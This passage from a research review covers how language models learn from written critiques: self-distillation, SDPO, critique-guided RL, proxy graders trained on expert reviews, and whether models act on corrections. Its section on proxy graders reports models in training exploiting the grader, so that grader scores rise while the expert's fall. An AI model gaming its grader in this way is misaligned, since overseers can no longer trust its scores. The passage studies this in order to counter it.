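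The ratio of probabilities causes trouble in practice, because it is a product over every token in the answer. On problems from AIME 2024, the average logarithm of the ratio was only 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole answer, which corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{61}$. A few answers would then dominate the training. Limiting the ratio to a fixed range still left training unstable, so Song and colleagues dropped it:

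$$\big(R(x_0,y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)$$

This is no longer the exact gradient, but it is much steadier. It makes the model more likely to give a good second answer on its first try, and less likely to give a bad one.

### What to compare the second attempt with

GRPO would normally use the average score of the second attempts as the baseline. Suppose the model answers each task eight times and its second attempts succeed 95% of the time. All eight second attempts are right in $0.95^8\approx 66\%$ of groups. The average in those groups is 1, so every answer has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing from these second attempts, even though they are the most worth imitating.

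Song and colleagues use the average score of the *first* attempts instead. If that average is 0.2, a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.2. The advantage of a correct second answer shrinks as first attempts improve, and reaches zero only when all of them are correct.

They also considered subtracting the score of the particular first answer that the critic commented on. The difference measures how much each critique helped, but it is zero whenever both answers are right, even if the second is a cleaner solution. It is also usually noisier than the result of subtracting an average.

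In tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the first-attempt baseline worked better than the second-attempt one. Both did better than imitating only the right second answers, which teaches nothing from the wrong ones. *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) does limit imitation to successful second attempts, which the model writes after reviewing its own work. The paper warns that second attempts can dominate early training, when most first attempts fail, and make it unstable.

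### Predicting the critique

Self-distillation uses a critique only through the second answer, so any advice the model fails to act on is lost. The other method that Song and colleagues propose trains the model to predict the critique itself. The model reads a task and its own answer, and learns to write what the critic wrote. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on both attempts continues. The combined objective is

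$$J_{\text{MultiTurn}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

where $J_{\text{MultiTurn}}$ is the expected sum of the scores, $c$ is the critique of answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls how much the prediction counts.

This resembles the critique fine-tuning in the last section, but the mistakes are the model's own current ones, and the model also keeps practising answers. A failed attempt gives it a whole paragraph to learn from even if every attempt in the group failed, which is where the formal results of Song and colleagues predict the most benefit. Predicting the critique never shows the model what a better answer looks like, so any improvement has to come from changes to the weights it uses for both criticizing and answering.

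### Results on first attempts

| Test | Untrained | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
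| Stories (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Critiques more than doubled first-attempt accuracy on the puzzles but added only 2 to 8 points in mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test problems resemble the training problems. The same program generates the training and test puzzles, while the mathematics test, MATH500, differs from both collections of training problems.

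The untrained model's accuracy probably matters too. It solved more than a third of the MATH500 problems, so if it did about as well on the training problems, rewards alone gave it a good deal of information. But it almost always failed on the puzzles. After training on the grid task with rewards alone, it answered that no path existed, whatever the grid. Critiques helped it stop doing this.

The second attempts suggest a further reason. On Knights and Knaves, a model trained to predict critiques gets 88.0% right on the first attempt and 91.0% on the second, so the critic now adds little. On MATH500 (with DAPO training), the same method gets 56.7% and 77.1%. The gap was also about 20 points before training, when the scores were 37.6% and 58.3%.

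A critique of a mathematics answer often contains facts about that one problem. In one example, the model used the right method but made an addition error, and the critic told it that 54,872 + 1,969 = 56,841. On its second attempt, the model first calculated 56,861, then wrote that it had to be precise and switched to the critic's figure, so training on that answer would do little to improve its addition.

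Because the critic is much larger than the model and sometimes gives the answer away, part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model. No comparison trained Llama on Qwen's own solutions, which would have shown how much the critiques add beyond such copying.

Models trained to predict critiques can also critique their own answers. When Song and colleagues let them use these critiques to revise their answers for up to five rounds, accuracy rose for the first few rounds and then levelled off. In the critique fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, self-criticism slightly lowered scores on MATH. A model trained with rewards alone to write useful self-critiques improved no more on mathematics than one without that training.

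### Replacing the critique with "correct" or "incorrect"

Song and colleagues tested whether the words of a critique matter by replacing each critique with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. The model still got a second attempt, and everything else stayed the same. Self-distillation then worked much less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

The puzzles in this experiment had five characters, so there were 32 possible answers and "incorrect" ruled out only one. This gives the model little basis for improving its second attempt, which leaves self-distillation few good answers to learn from. When the model trained on summed scores without self-distillation, the wording of the feedback made almost no difference to its first attempts at Knights and Knaves, which had not benefited from the full critiques either.

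The experiment doesn't test the parts of a critique separately. The full version may locate the error, explain it and give the answer, while the short version does none of these. A critique that located the error but left out the answer would be a fairer test of a self-repair prompt.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) tries to make a right-or-wrong verdict more useful by first teaching the model to respond to it. After a wrong answer, the model reads a fixed sentence saying that it will start over, and learns to write a revised solution. A later stage uses this ability to revise to train the model's first attempts.

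### Rereading the first attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second attempt. Their method, SDPO, puts the feedback into the model's input and has the model recalculate the probability of each token in the answer it has already given. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

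where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the feedback makes a token less likely, the advantage is negative and training makes that token less likely without the feedback too.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most of the answer is still fine, and its tokens keep roughly the same probability, but the probability drops where the range needs to change. GRPO, by contrast, would give every token the same advantage. Recalculating probabilities is also much faster than writing a new answer.

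SDPO can in principle use any feedback in words, including a judge's comments. The main experiments used the output of a programming environment, such as a message reporting a division by zero on line 73, and correct answers from the model's other attempts. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training. GRPO raised its score to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. Training and scoring used the same problems, with half of the tests held back during training, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

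Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher could read:

| Added to the teacher's input | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own right answers | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The model learned most from error messages (negative evidence) and right answers (positive evidence) together. Adding the messages barely changed the teacher's accuracy but raised the student's by almost 6 points. Repeating the original attempt in the input made the teacher more likely to reproduce it, including its mistakes.

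SDPO uses the model as its own teacher, so the model has to be good enough to interpret the feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B learned less from SDPO than from GRPO.

SDPO can also learn from failures before the first success. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, Hübotter and colleagues gave the model up to 2,750 attempts at each and trained it with SDPO as it went. The model found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Without training, repeated attempts succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and attempts that kept earlier feedback in the conversation succeeded in 35.6%. These conversations eventually exceeded the model's input limit and lost their oldest feedback, whereas training stores its effects in the weights.

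### A close correction or a model solution

A teacher model that rereads an answer alongside a complete solution still has to find where the two diverge. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* measured how much more the teacher's probabilities changed at a known error than elsewhere in the same answer. On a set of competition problems, with a small Qwen model as the teacher, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations when the teacher had read the correct solution and 0.99 when it had read a critique by GPT-5.2.

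GPT-5.2 had seen the same solution, so its critique added no outside information about the problem. The critique gave the result of a search for errors, which the teacher doesn't do when it only calculates probabilities. This search takes some ability. Given the solution, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence at or near a real error in 62% of wrong answers, while the small model did so in 18%. The small model's own critiques were correspondingly less useful and moved the measure to only 0.25.

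Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested whether such differences affect what a model learns. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in three ways and compared its average accuracy over 12 attempts at each of 30 problems:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 19.7% |
| Teacher reads a complete solution | 30.6% |
| Teacher reads a step-by-step correction of the model's answer | 35.8% |

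For the last row, a larger model copied each correct step word for word and replaced the wrong ones, changing as little as possible, which is close to a recast. A complete solution by someone else uses different wording and perhaps a different method, so it lowers the probability of nearly every token, even in a correct answer. Telling the teacher that a step was correct without repeating it had a similar effect.

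Long's account of second-language learning also favours recasts that change little, but Long's reason is that human attention is limited. The self-distillation comparison is small, however. The two kinds differ by fewer than two problems out of 30, and Kara and Ersoy used the same 30 problems to choose the best checkpoint for each method.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the text close to the model's answer in another way. The critic quotes each wrong sentence and supplies a fix. The model then rewrites its answer only from its last error onwards, and learns to produce the revised answer without the critique.

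### A verdict, an answer or a step-by-step critique

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared three kinds of feedback directly. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary rewards until it stopped improving. It still failed 29% of its training questions on all four tries. They then asked it to revise those answers after reading one of the following:

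- a bare verdict that the solution was incorrect
- the verdict and the right answer
- a step-by-step critique that ended in a verdict

Their training method, Critique-GRPO, also uses such revisions. If all the model's attempts at a question fail, the model revises them using the feedback, and the method adds a few of the revisions to the group of original answers. Training then treats the revisions as if the model had written them without the feedback. The last two columns of the table give average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

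| Feedback | Failed questions that revision fixed | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only (best version) | – | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Bare verdict | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Verdict and answer | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The step-by-step critique helped the model correct its answers to about eight times as many questions as either alternative. Giving the model the right answer didn't help, which is surprising because the model could have copied it. Either the model kept to its own reasoning, or the scoring didn't accept a copied answer.

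After training, the critique's advantage over the bare verdict shrinks to about 2.5 points, probably in part because the feedback is used only on questions where every attempt failed. A critique can also fix an answer with information that applies only to that question. The number of answers a critique fixes is therefore a poor guide to how much the model learns from it, just as repair, a student's correction of an error after feedback, is a poor guide to learning in a classroom.

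Even the bare verdict beat training on rewards alone by about 2 points, so part of the benefit comes from a second try rather than from the content of a critique. How training weights the revisions also matters. Zhang and colleagues give extra weight to words in a successful revision that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding critiques alone raised the average by only 0.6 points. Selecting the better revisions added 0.7, and the weighting added another 3.1.

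The critic doesn't have to be a stronger general model. Critiques from a 7-billion-weight model trained specially to criticize mathematics led to an average of 48.0%, slightly above the 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o. When Qwen3-8B criticized its own answers, it reached 68.1% after training, almost the same as with another model's critiques. These results make it less likely that the gains in this experiment came mainly from copying a better model.

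### Tasks without a right answer

Nearly all these experiments use tasks whose answers software can check, where written feedback is least needed. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-attempt loop to tasks such as playing a character, negotiating and imitating a particular person's writing. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, scored each attempt and explained what to improve. In one negotiation, the model had to sell something for at least $17.30. Early in training, the judge criticized it for insulting the buyer and never finding terms the buyer could accept. Later, the judge criticized its offers for being too complicated.

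Their method compares each answer's score with the average over first and second attempts together. If 20% of first attempts and 95% of second attempts succeed, that average is 0.575. A correct second answer scores 1, which is 0.425 above the average, so good revisions keep an advantage here too.

Across ten tasks, the model's average score rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with rewards only and to 0.726 with written feedback. Written feedback did better on eight of the ten, but each task had only about 100 test cases, so several of the differences could be due to chance. The trained model outscored the judge, GPT-5-nano, on nine tasks, so it wasn't just learning to imitate the judge. However, GPT-5-nano also scored most of the subjective tests, and a model trained on its comments may have learned what it scores highly.

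Written feedback helped most clearly with keeping secrets, which the overall score did not show separately. In the social simulations, where characters sometimes have secrets, training on a single score made the model worse at keeping them. With written feedback, the judge could mention a leaked secret separately, and the model kept secrets better.

Sun and colleagues also tried SDPO on these conversations, and most of its scores collapsed. Programming errors and missed opportunities in a negotiation may call for different methods. A division by zero happens at a particular line, so rereading the program can lower the probability of the faulty tokens. If the model never suggested a compromise, no particular token is wrong, but a second attempt gives the model a chance to suggest one.

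## How much expert effort written feedback saves

Most of the critics in the reinforcement learning experiments were models, which can write critiques with little human effort. A human expert's time is scarcer, and the effort required depends on how many outputs the expert reviews, how long each review takes, and how much skill it requires. Written feedback usually takes longer to give than a score, so it saves an expert time only if the time saved by doing fewer reviews exceeds the time added by making each one longer.

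### Minutes per review

Few researchers have timed people giving feedback, and none seem to have compared scores, preferences, critiques and full rewrites on the same outputs. Scheurer and colleagues came closest by having annotators compare, criticize and write short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers compared four answers to a question or marked the errors in one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues timed annotators who chose between two long answers. Some of these annotators also marked what they liked and disliked and gave reasons. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people judged chatbot replies and then explained their judgments aloud. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives time estimates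 for passages from books.

| Task | Preference or judgment | Critique, marked errors or reasons | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | 62 seconds | 183 seconds | 196 seconds |
| Answers to questions (Wu and colleagues) | 6 minutes for four answers | 6 minutes for one answer | 15 minutes |
| Pairs of long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | 455 seconds, including the preference | – |
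| Chatbot replies (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 56–57 seconds | About 5 minutes more | – |
| Book passages, including reading (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*) | 4 minutes | – | 6.5 minutes |

Writing a critique of a Reddit summary took annotators three times as long as choosing between two summaries, and almost as long as writing a new one. The critiques averaged 20 tokens, so annotators probably spent most of the three minutes each one took deciding what to say. When they compared two long answers, marking the faults and giving reasons added 9% to the time. They had to read both answers closely anyway, and marking the faults may have helped them choose faster.

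Each judgment takes less time when a person makes several after a single reading. The book researchers had people compare three pairs of summaries for each passage they read, which cut the estimated time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3.

Giving a preference can be quicker than giving a score. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparison. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no clear difference for captions, which took about 10 seconds either way. The time needed for a single type of feedback also varies widely. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per preference, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

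Teachers face a similar choice when they mark essays. *Marking Errors in Compositions* (2009), a blog summary of an article by J. Chandler, reports that underlining errors takes teachers less time than correcting them, but that corrections lead to the most accurate revisions.

### What the extra minutes buy

The extra 36 seconds helped CH-Wang and colleagues train a better model. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the disliked parts of its answers one at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. People rated the result 169 Elo points above a model trained on plain preferences, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points.

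An explanation can save far more time if software can apply it to new cases. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to label sentences and explain each label. One task was to decide whether a sentence described two people as married, and a typical reason was that "her husband" appeared within three words of the second name. A program turned each reason into a rule and used the rules to label thousands of other sentences. The researchers then trained a classifier on those sentences.

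Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels. On the marriage task they did better than 3,000 labels, though not as well as 10,000. On a task about proteins they did only about as well as 150 labels. Hancock and colleagues describe this as 5 to 100 times faster, but they are comparing the number of explanations with the number of labels. Measured by collection time, explanations were about 2.5 times faster for proteins and more than 50 times faster for marriages. With enough labels, ordinary training did better than the explanations, and the rules derived from them mislabelled some sentences.

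More detailed feedback isn't always a better use of annotators' effort. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) compared image-generation reward models trained on overall preferences with ones trained on judgments of separate attributes. For the same budget, overall preferences produced a more accurate reward model, assuming that each extra judgment cost the same. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model, and its picks beat the summaries from every model they fine-tuned, including the one trained on revisions guided by critiques. The comparisons took a third of the annotators' time, but the method needs 64 summaries for every request.

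### Who can write a useful critique

The number of critiques a model needs seems to depend on who writes them. GPT-3 learned less from hired annotators' critiques than from the researchers' own, though the annotators were hardly careless. Scheurer and colleagues selected 31 people after a trial, checked their work and spent $40,000 on the data and human evaluations.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques on a much larger scale, from more than 7,000 people. For questions about science and code, these people needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. Three to five people critiqued each response in 50 to 250 words, and the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. Other annotators then edited the responses. Many early edits followed the editor's own opinion instead of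 the critiques, and some had to be redone. One good edit could therefore require work from half a dozen people, which is hard to arrange in a field with few experts.

### A grader that learns from the expert

Ye and Benton try to reduce the number of expert reviews by training a second model, the proxy grader, to judge as the expert would. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The expert writes critiques of some of the model's outputs and scores them.
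2. The proxy grader learns from these reviews.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the proxy grader's scores.
4. The expert reviews new outputs, and the researchers update the grader.

The updates matter because a model in training finds ways to raise the grader's scores that the expert doesn't value, so the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. In one test on stories, Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with graders from different rounds. The second- and third-round graders produced the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not.

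The method was tested on two tasks that software can't check. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each proxy grader started as a copy of the model it would grade.

To find the attainable gain, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 reviews. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each proxy grader achieved, and how many fewer expert reviews it needed:

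| Proxy grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught by the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in its instructions | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer reviews | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more reviews | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

A strong model wrote the rubrics, which are grading instructions based on ten reviews. They helped with stories, but for plans a grader using them did no better than an untaught one. Haiku 4.5's training may already have covered most of what a rubric could add.

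Ten reviews are very few, but testing a rubric takes many more. For stories, Ye and Benton wrote 20 sets of instructions and used 800 expert reviews to find the three that best matched the expert's judgments. They used further reviews to detect when the model had begun to exploit the grader, which brought the total to about 3,000.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch. Training on a small number of reviews made the grader agree less with the expert. The smallest successful run on stories began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in each later round. If a person took ten minutes to read and criticize a story, the first batch alone would take 500 hours. That is far less work than writing 100,000 reviews, but still too much for an expert who has time for only a few hundred.

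Carefully choosing which outputs the expert reviewed didn't reduce the number needed. Ye and Benton tried picking those on which the grader's scores varied most, and those on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method produced better grading instructions than a random sample. Two sets of instructions written from the same reviews differed more in quality than the averages for the selection methods did. The test covered only instructions, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

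### Feedback without scores, and scores without feedback

The savings in the table are relative to having the expert review every output, so much of the saving comes from using a proxy grader. To see whether the expert's written feedback mattered, Ye and Benton varied what the story grader learned from.

In one version, the grader read the expert's critique of a story, without the score, and wrote its own assessment and score. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to produce the rest from the story alone. A second version also showed the grader the expert's score and the reasoning behind it. Both versions achieved about 80% of the attainable gain, so adding the score and reasoning made no measurable difference. Experts who find it hard to choose between close scores, such as 71 and 74, could apparently give only the critique.

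The opposite version kept the scores and dropped the critiques. It received as many reviews as the largest fine-tuning run and started with 20,000, compared with 3,000 for the critique-only version. Even so, each update brought the score-only grader back into agreement with the expert only briefly. The model learned to exploit the grader within 200 training steps, and the agreement collapsed again.

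A score carries far less information than a critique, which may explain part of the difference. But the grader that learned from critiques also wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader gave a score directly. Writing the assessment may itself make a grader harder to fool. A fairer test would show the grader only the expert's score and have it write an assessment to match.

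Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs that used identical data but different random seeds. More importantly, no human expert took part. Claude Opus wrote the critiques, which were always long. It followed one set of instructions about what makes a good story, and when it scored the same story again, the scores were usually within a few points of each other. *HelpSteer3* found that human critics are less consistent, so a grader might need many more of their critiques to learn the same standard.

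### Telling and showing

An expert can also show a learner what to do instead of describing it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with written messages, using pairs of people playing an online game. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes, some of which added a point and others subtracted one. The teacher, who could see the values, watched and then either sent written messages or replayed the round as a demonstration. After ten rounds, the learner had to say which of the eight kinds of shape added a point.

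In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, written messages taught the rule better than demonstrations overall, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Demonstrations worked nearly as well when a single feature decided an object's value, for example if all blue objects were good. When the rule combined features, learners who saw demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who watched a teacher collect mostly triangles could conclude that all triangles were good.

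In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who wrote messages had to describe positions on the screen. They wrote more, and their learners scored worse than learners who saw demonstrations, even when the rule was simple. Demonstrations worked as well as before, since the teacher only had to collect the right objects. Telling is therefore efficient when teacher and learner can describe the task in the same terms. An expert who dislikes a story but can't say why might do better to rewrite a paragraph.

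Teachers can also leave things out of their messages. In an earlier study with the same title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects but mentioned the worthless ones late or never.

Ye and Benton's grading instructions are a rough parallel, since a rubric is a description of what to look for and graded examples are illustrations of it. When one set of instructions covered all the stories, the model exploited graders with five examples sooner than graders with a rubric. When each story topic had its own instructions, examples led to about 35% of the attainable gain and rubrics to very little. Examples may be enough when the next case is similar, but a rubric may help more when one set of instructions has to cover many topics.

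Teaching by demonstration instead of explanation can also shift effort from the teacher to the learner. In Sumers and colleagues' game, teachers found moderately complex rules easy to demonstrate, but their learners found the game hard because they had to work out the rules themselves. This would suit a busy expert teaching a model, which doesn't get tired, if demonstrations were always so easy to give. Teachers in the game only had to play a round, but for Wu and colleagues' questions, writing an answer took more than twice as long as marking the errors in an existing one.

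## Whether models act on corrections in a conversation

An expert's ten minutes on a critique are wasted if the model then gives the same answer again. Pupils often miss a recast, but a model has the whole of a written correction in its input. If its next answer is no better, either the correction was poor or the model failed to use it. (Whether a critique changes later conversations is a separate question, because that takes training.)

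### Ten tries at a problem

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to make corrections as easy to use as possible. A model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts still in its input. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare verdict that the answer is wrong
- a critique that the model itself writes after reading the correct answer
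- a critique by a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which has also read the correct answer

The critics also read a full solution where one existed. They were instructed not to reveal the answer, and software masked it if they did. The critiques were therefore self-repair prompts, though often detailed enough to identify the wrong step and describe how to redo it.

Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (73.3%) with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, eight more than when it was told only whether its answers were correct. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it reached 96.5% with critiques and 85.9% without them. The 85.9% is surprising because each question has four options, so a model that eliminated each rejected option would need at most four tries. On other multiple-choice tests, too, models kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled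 out.

Even with the best feedback, models fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimated this ceiling for each test, allowing for faulty feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

They then had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong at the end. Between 63% and 100% of these errors followed clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and whether Claude used extended reasoning. Faulty feedback explained most of the others. Two people checked a sample of o4-mini's labels and agreed with 96% of them.

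Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call such errors feedback resistance, a term that covers more than refusal to follow advice. A model that follows the advice but makes a new arithmetic mistake also counts as resistant. In one task, models had to multiply ordinary numbers by the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20% after ten rounds, which looks more like inability than refusal.

Several obvious explanations did not account for why models failed to correct their answers. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to correct it. Llama-3.3 was no more resistant on questions about well-known people and places, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps in a problem made little difference, and different models kept failing on different questions. Making the model's outputs more random hardly helped. Having it write 25 answers and discarding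 those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy stayed below the ceiling.

### Tests on newer models

The strongest models of 2026 follow simple, exact corrections almost perfectly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as writing a text of an exact length that keeps certain words. After each draft, the software listed everything still wrong, including how many words to add or cut. Within eight revisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%. The weakest, the small Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded on 17.4%.

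Model size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, higher than several much larger models. When Llama and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded on 76.2% and Qwen on 17.1%, so Llama's advantage did not come from its own first drafts.

Harder tasks still cause trouble. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks in coding, medicine, following instructions and applying specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 then read 842 of the revisions and judged whether each had dealt with the feedback:

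| What the revision dealt with | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| None of the feedback | 22% |
| Some of it | 34% |
| All of it | 44% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to play an adviser on side jobs who declines questions on other subjects. It answered a user who asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision, GPT-5.2 kept the answer and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Revisions that addressed all the feedback could also fail, because fixing one problem sometimes violated a requirement that the earlier draft had met.

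The content of the feedback mattered more than whether it came as a critique. On the specialist tasks, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements missed on the first attempt a later attempt met:

| What the model got | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just a fresh attempt | 36.5% |
| Verdict that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| Critique by a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
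| Critique by a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Feedback from a critic that didn't know the grading criteria helped no more than a fresh attempt. A critic that knew them had an advantage partly because it could reveal what the graders wanted, which the model had no other way to learn. Verdicts without explanations did help Claude Sonnet 4.6 with code, raising its success by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, apparently because it could work out why a program had failed.

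More informative feedback isn't always better, even for a capable model. Under two styles of instruction, GPT-5-Thinking solved more of the planning puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) as the feedback became more informative, but under a third style it solved fewer.

### Going round in circles

When a model fails to improve, it often repeats itself. In tests by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, depending on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models received their true score after each attempt, yet 31% of runs on a set of software problems still ended in a repeated answer. Some models repeat themselves far more than others. Yen and colleagues found that Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6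 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Models may fail to act on corrections partly because the failed attempt stays in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models' most likely next step was exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call available to copy. A teacher who repeats a learner's error with emphasis, as in "Yesterday he GO to school?", relies on the learner to recognize that "go" is wrong. The same correction may make a small model more likely to write "go".

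Deleting the history is only a partial remedy. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed the earlier exchanges from runs that had begun to repeat, two small models broke out of the repetition 42 and 49 points more often, but their final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, which made little difference to coding but lowered success on medical questions by 14 points.

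### Critics that learn from the revision

If what a critique contains matters so much, a critic could learn from what happens to the answer afterwards. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had critics write four critiques of each answer, and had the model that wrote the answer revise it five times after each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the original. The reward for a critique $c$ was the average result over its $M$ revisions:

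$$U(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $j$ to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The reward ignores how good the critique itself sounds. For comparison, they trained other critics to write the kind of critique that a judge model prefers to read. The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B as the critic:

| Critic | Preference for the revision (ties count half) | School mathematics problems right after revision |
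|---|---|---|
| None (the model revises alone) | 72.6% | 54.4% |
| Untrained | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on the critiques a judge preferred | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Trained on the results of revision | 84.3% | 71.0% |

Before any revision, 42.1% of the mathematics answers were right.

Human evaluators' preferences between critiques also poorly predicted how useful the critiques were. Evaluators preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques to the preference-trained critic's only slightly more often than the reverse (38% to 29.5%), but they preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin (47.5% to 27%). According to Yu and colleagues, the preference-trained critic often analysed errors more thoroughly but gave vaguer advice, while the more useful critiques set out concrete steps the model could carry out. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote the revisions, so a stronger model may need less detailed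 instructions.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic only for the revision can fail when the critic must also judge whether the original answer is wrong. When they rewarded the critic whenever the final answer was right, it became too cautious, protecting right answers but leaving many wrong ones alone. When they gave it full reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a fifth of that for keeping a right one, it became too aggressive and led the model to abandon right answers.

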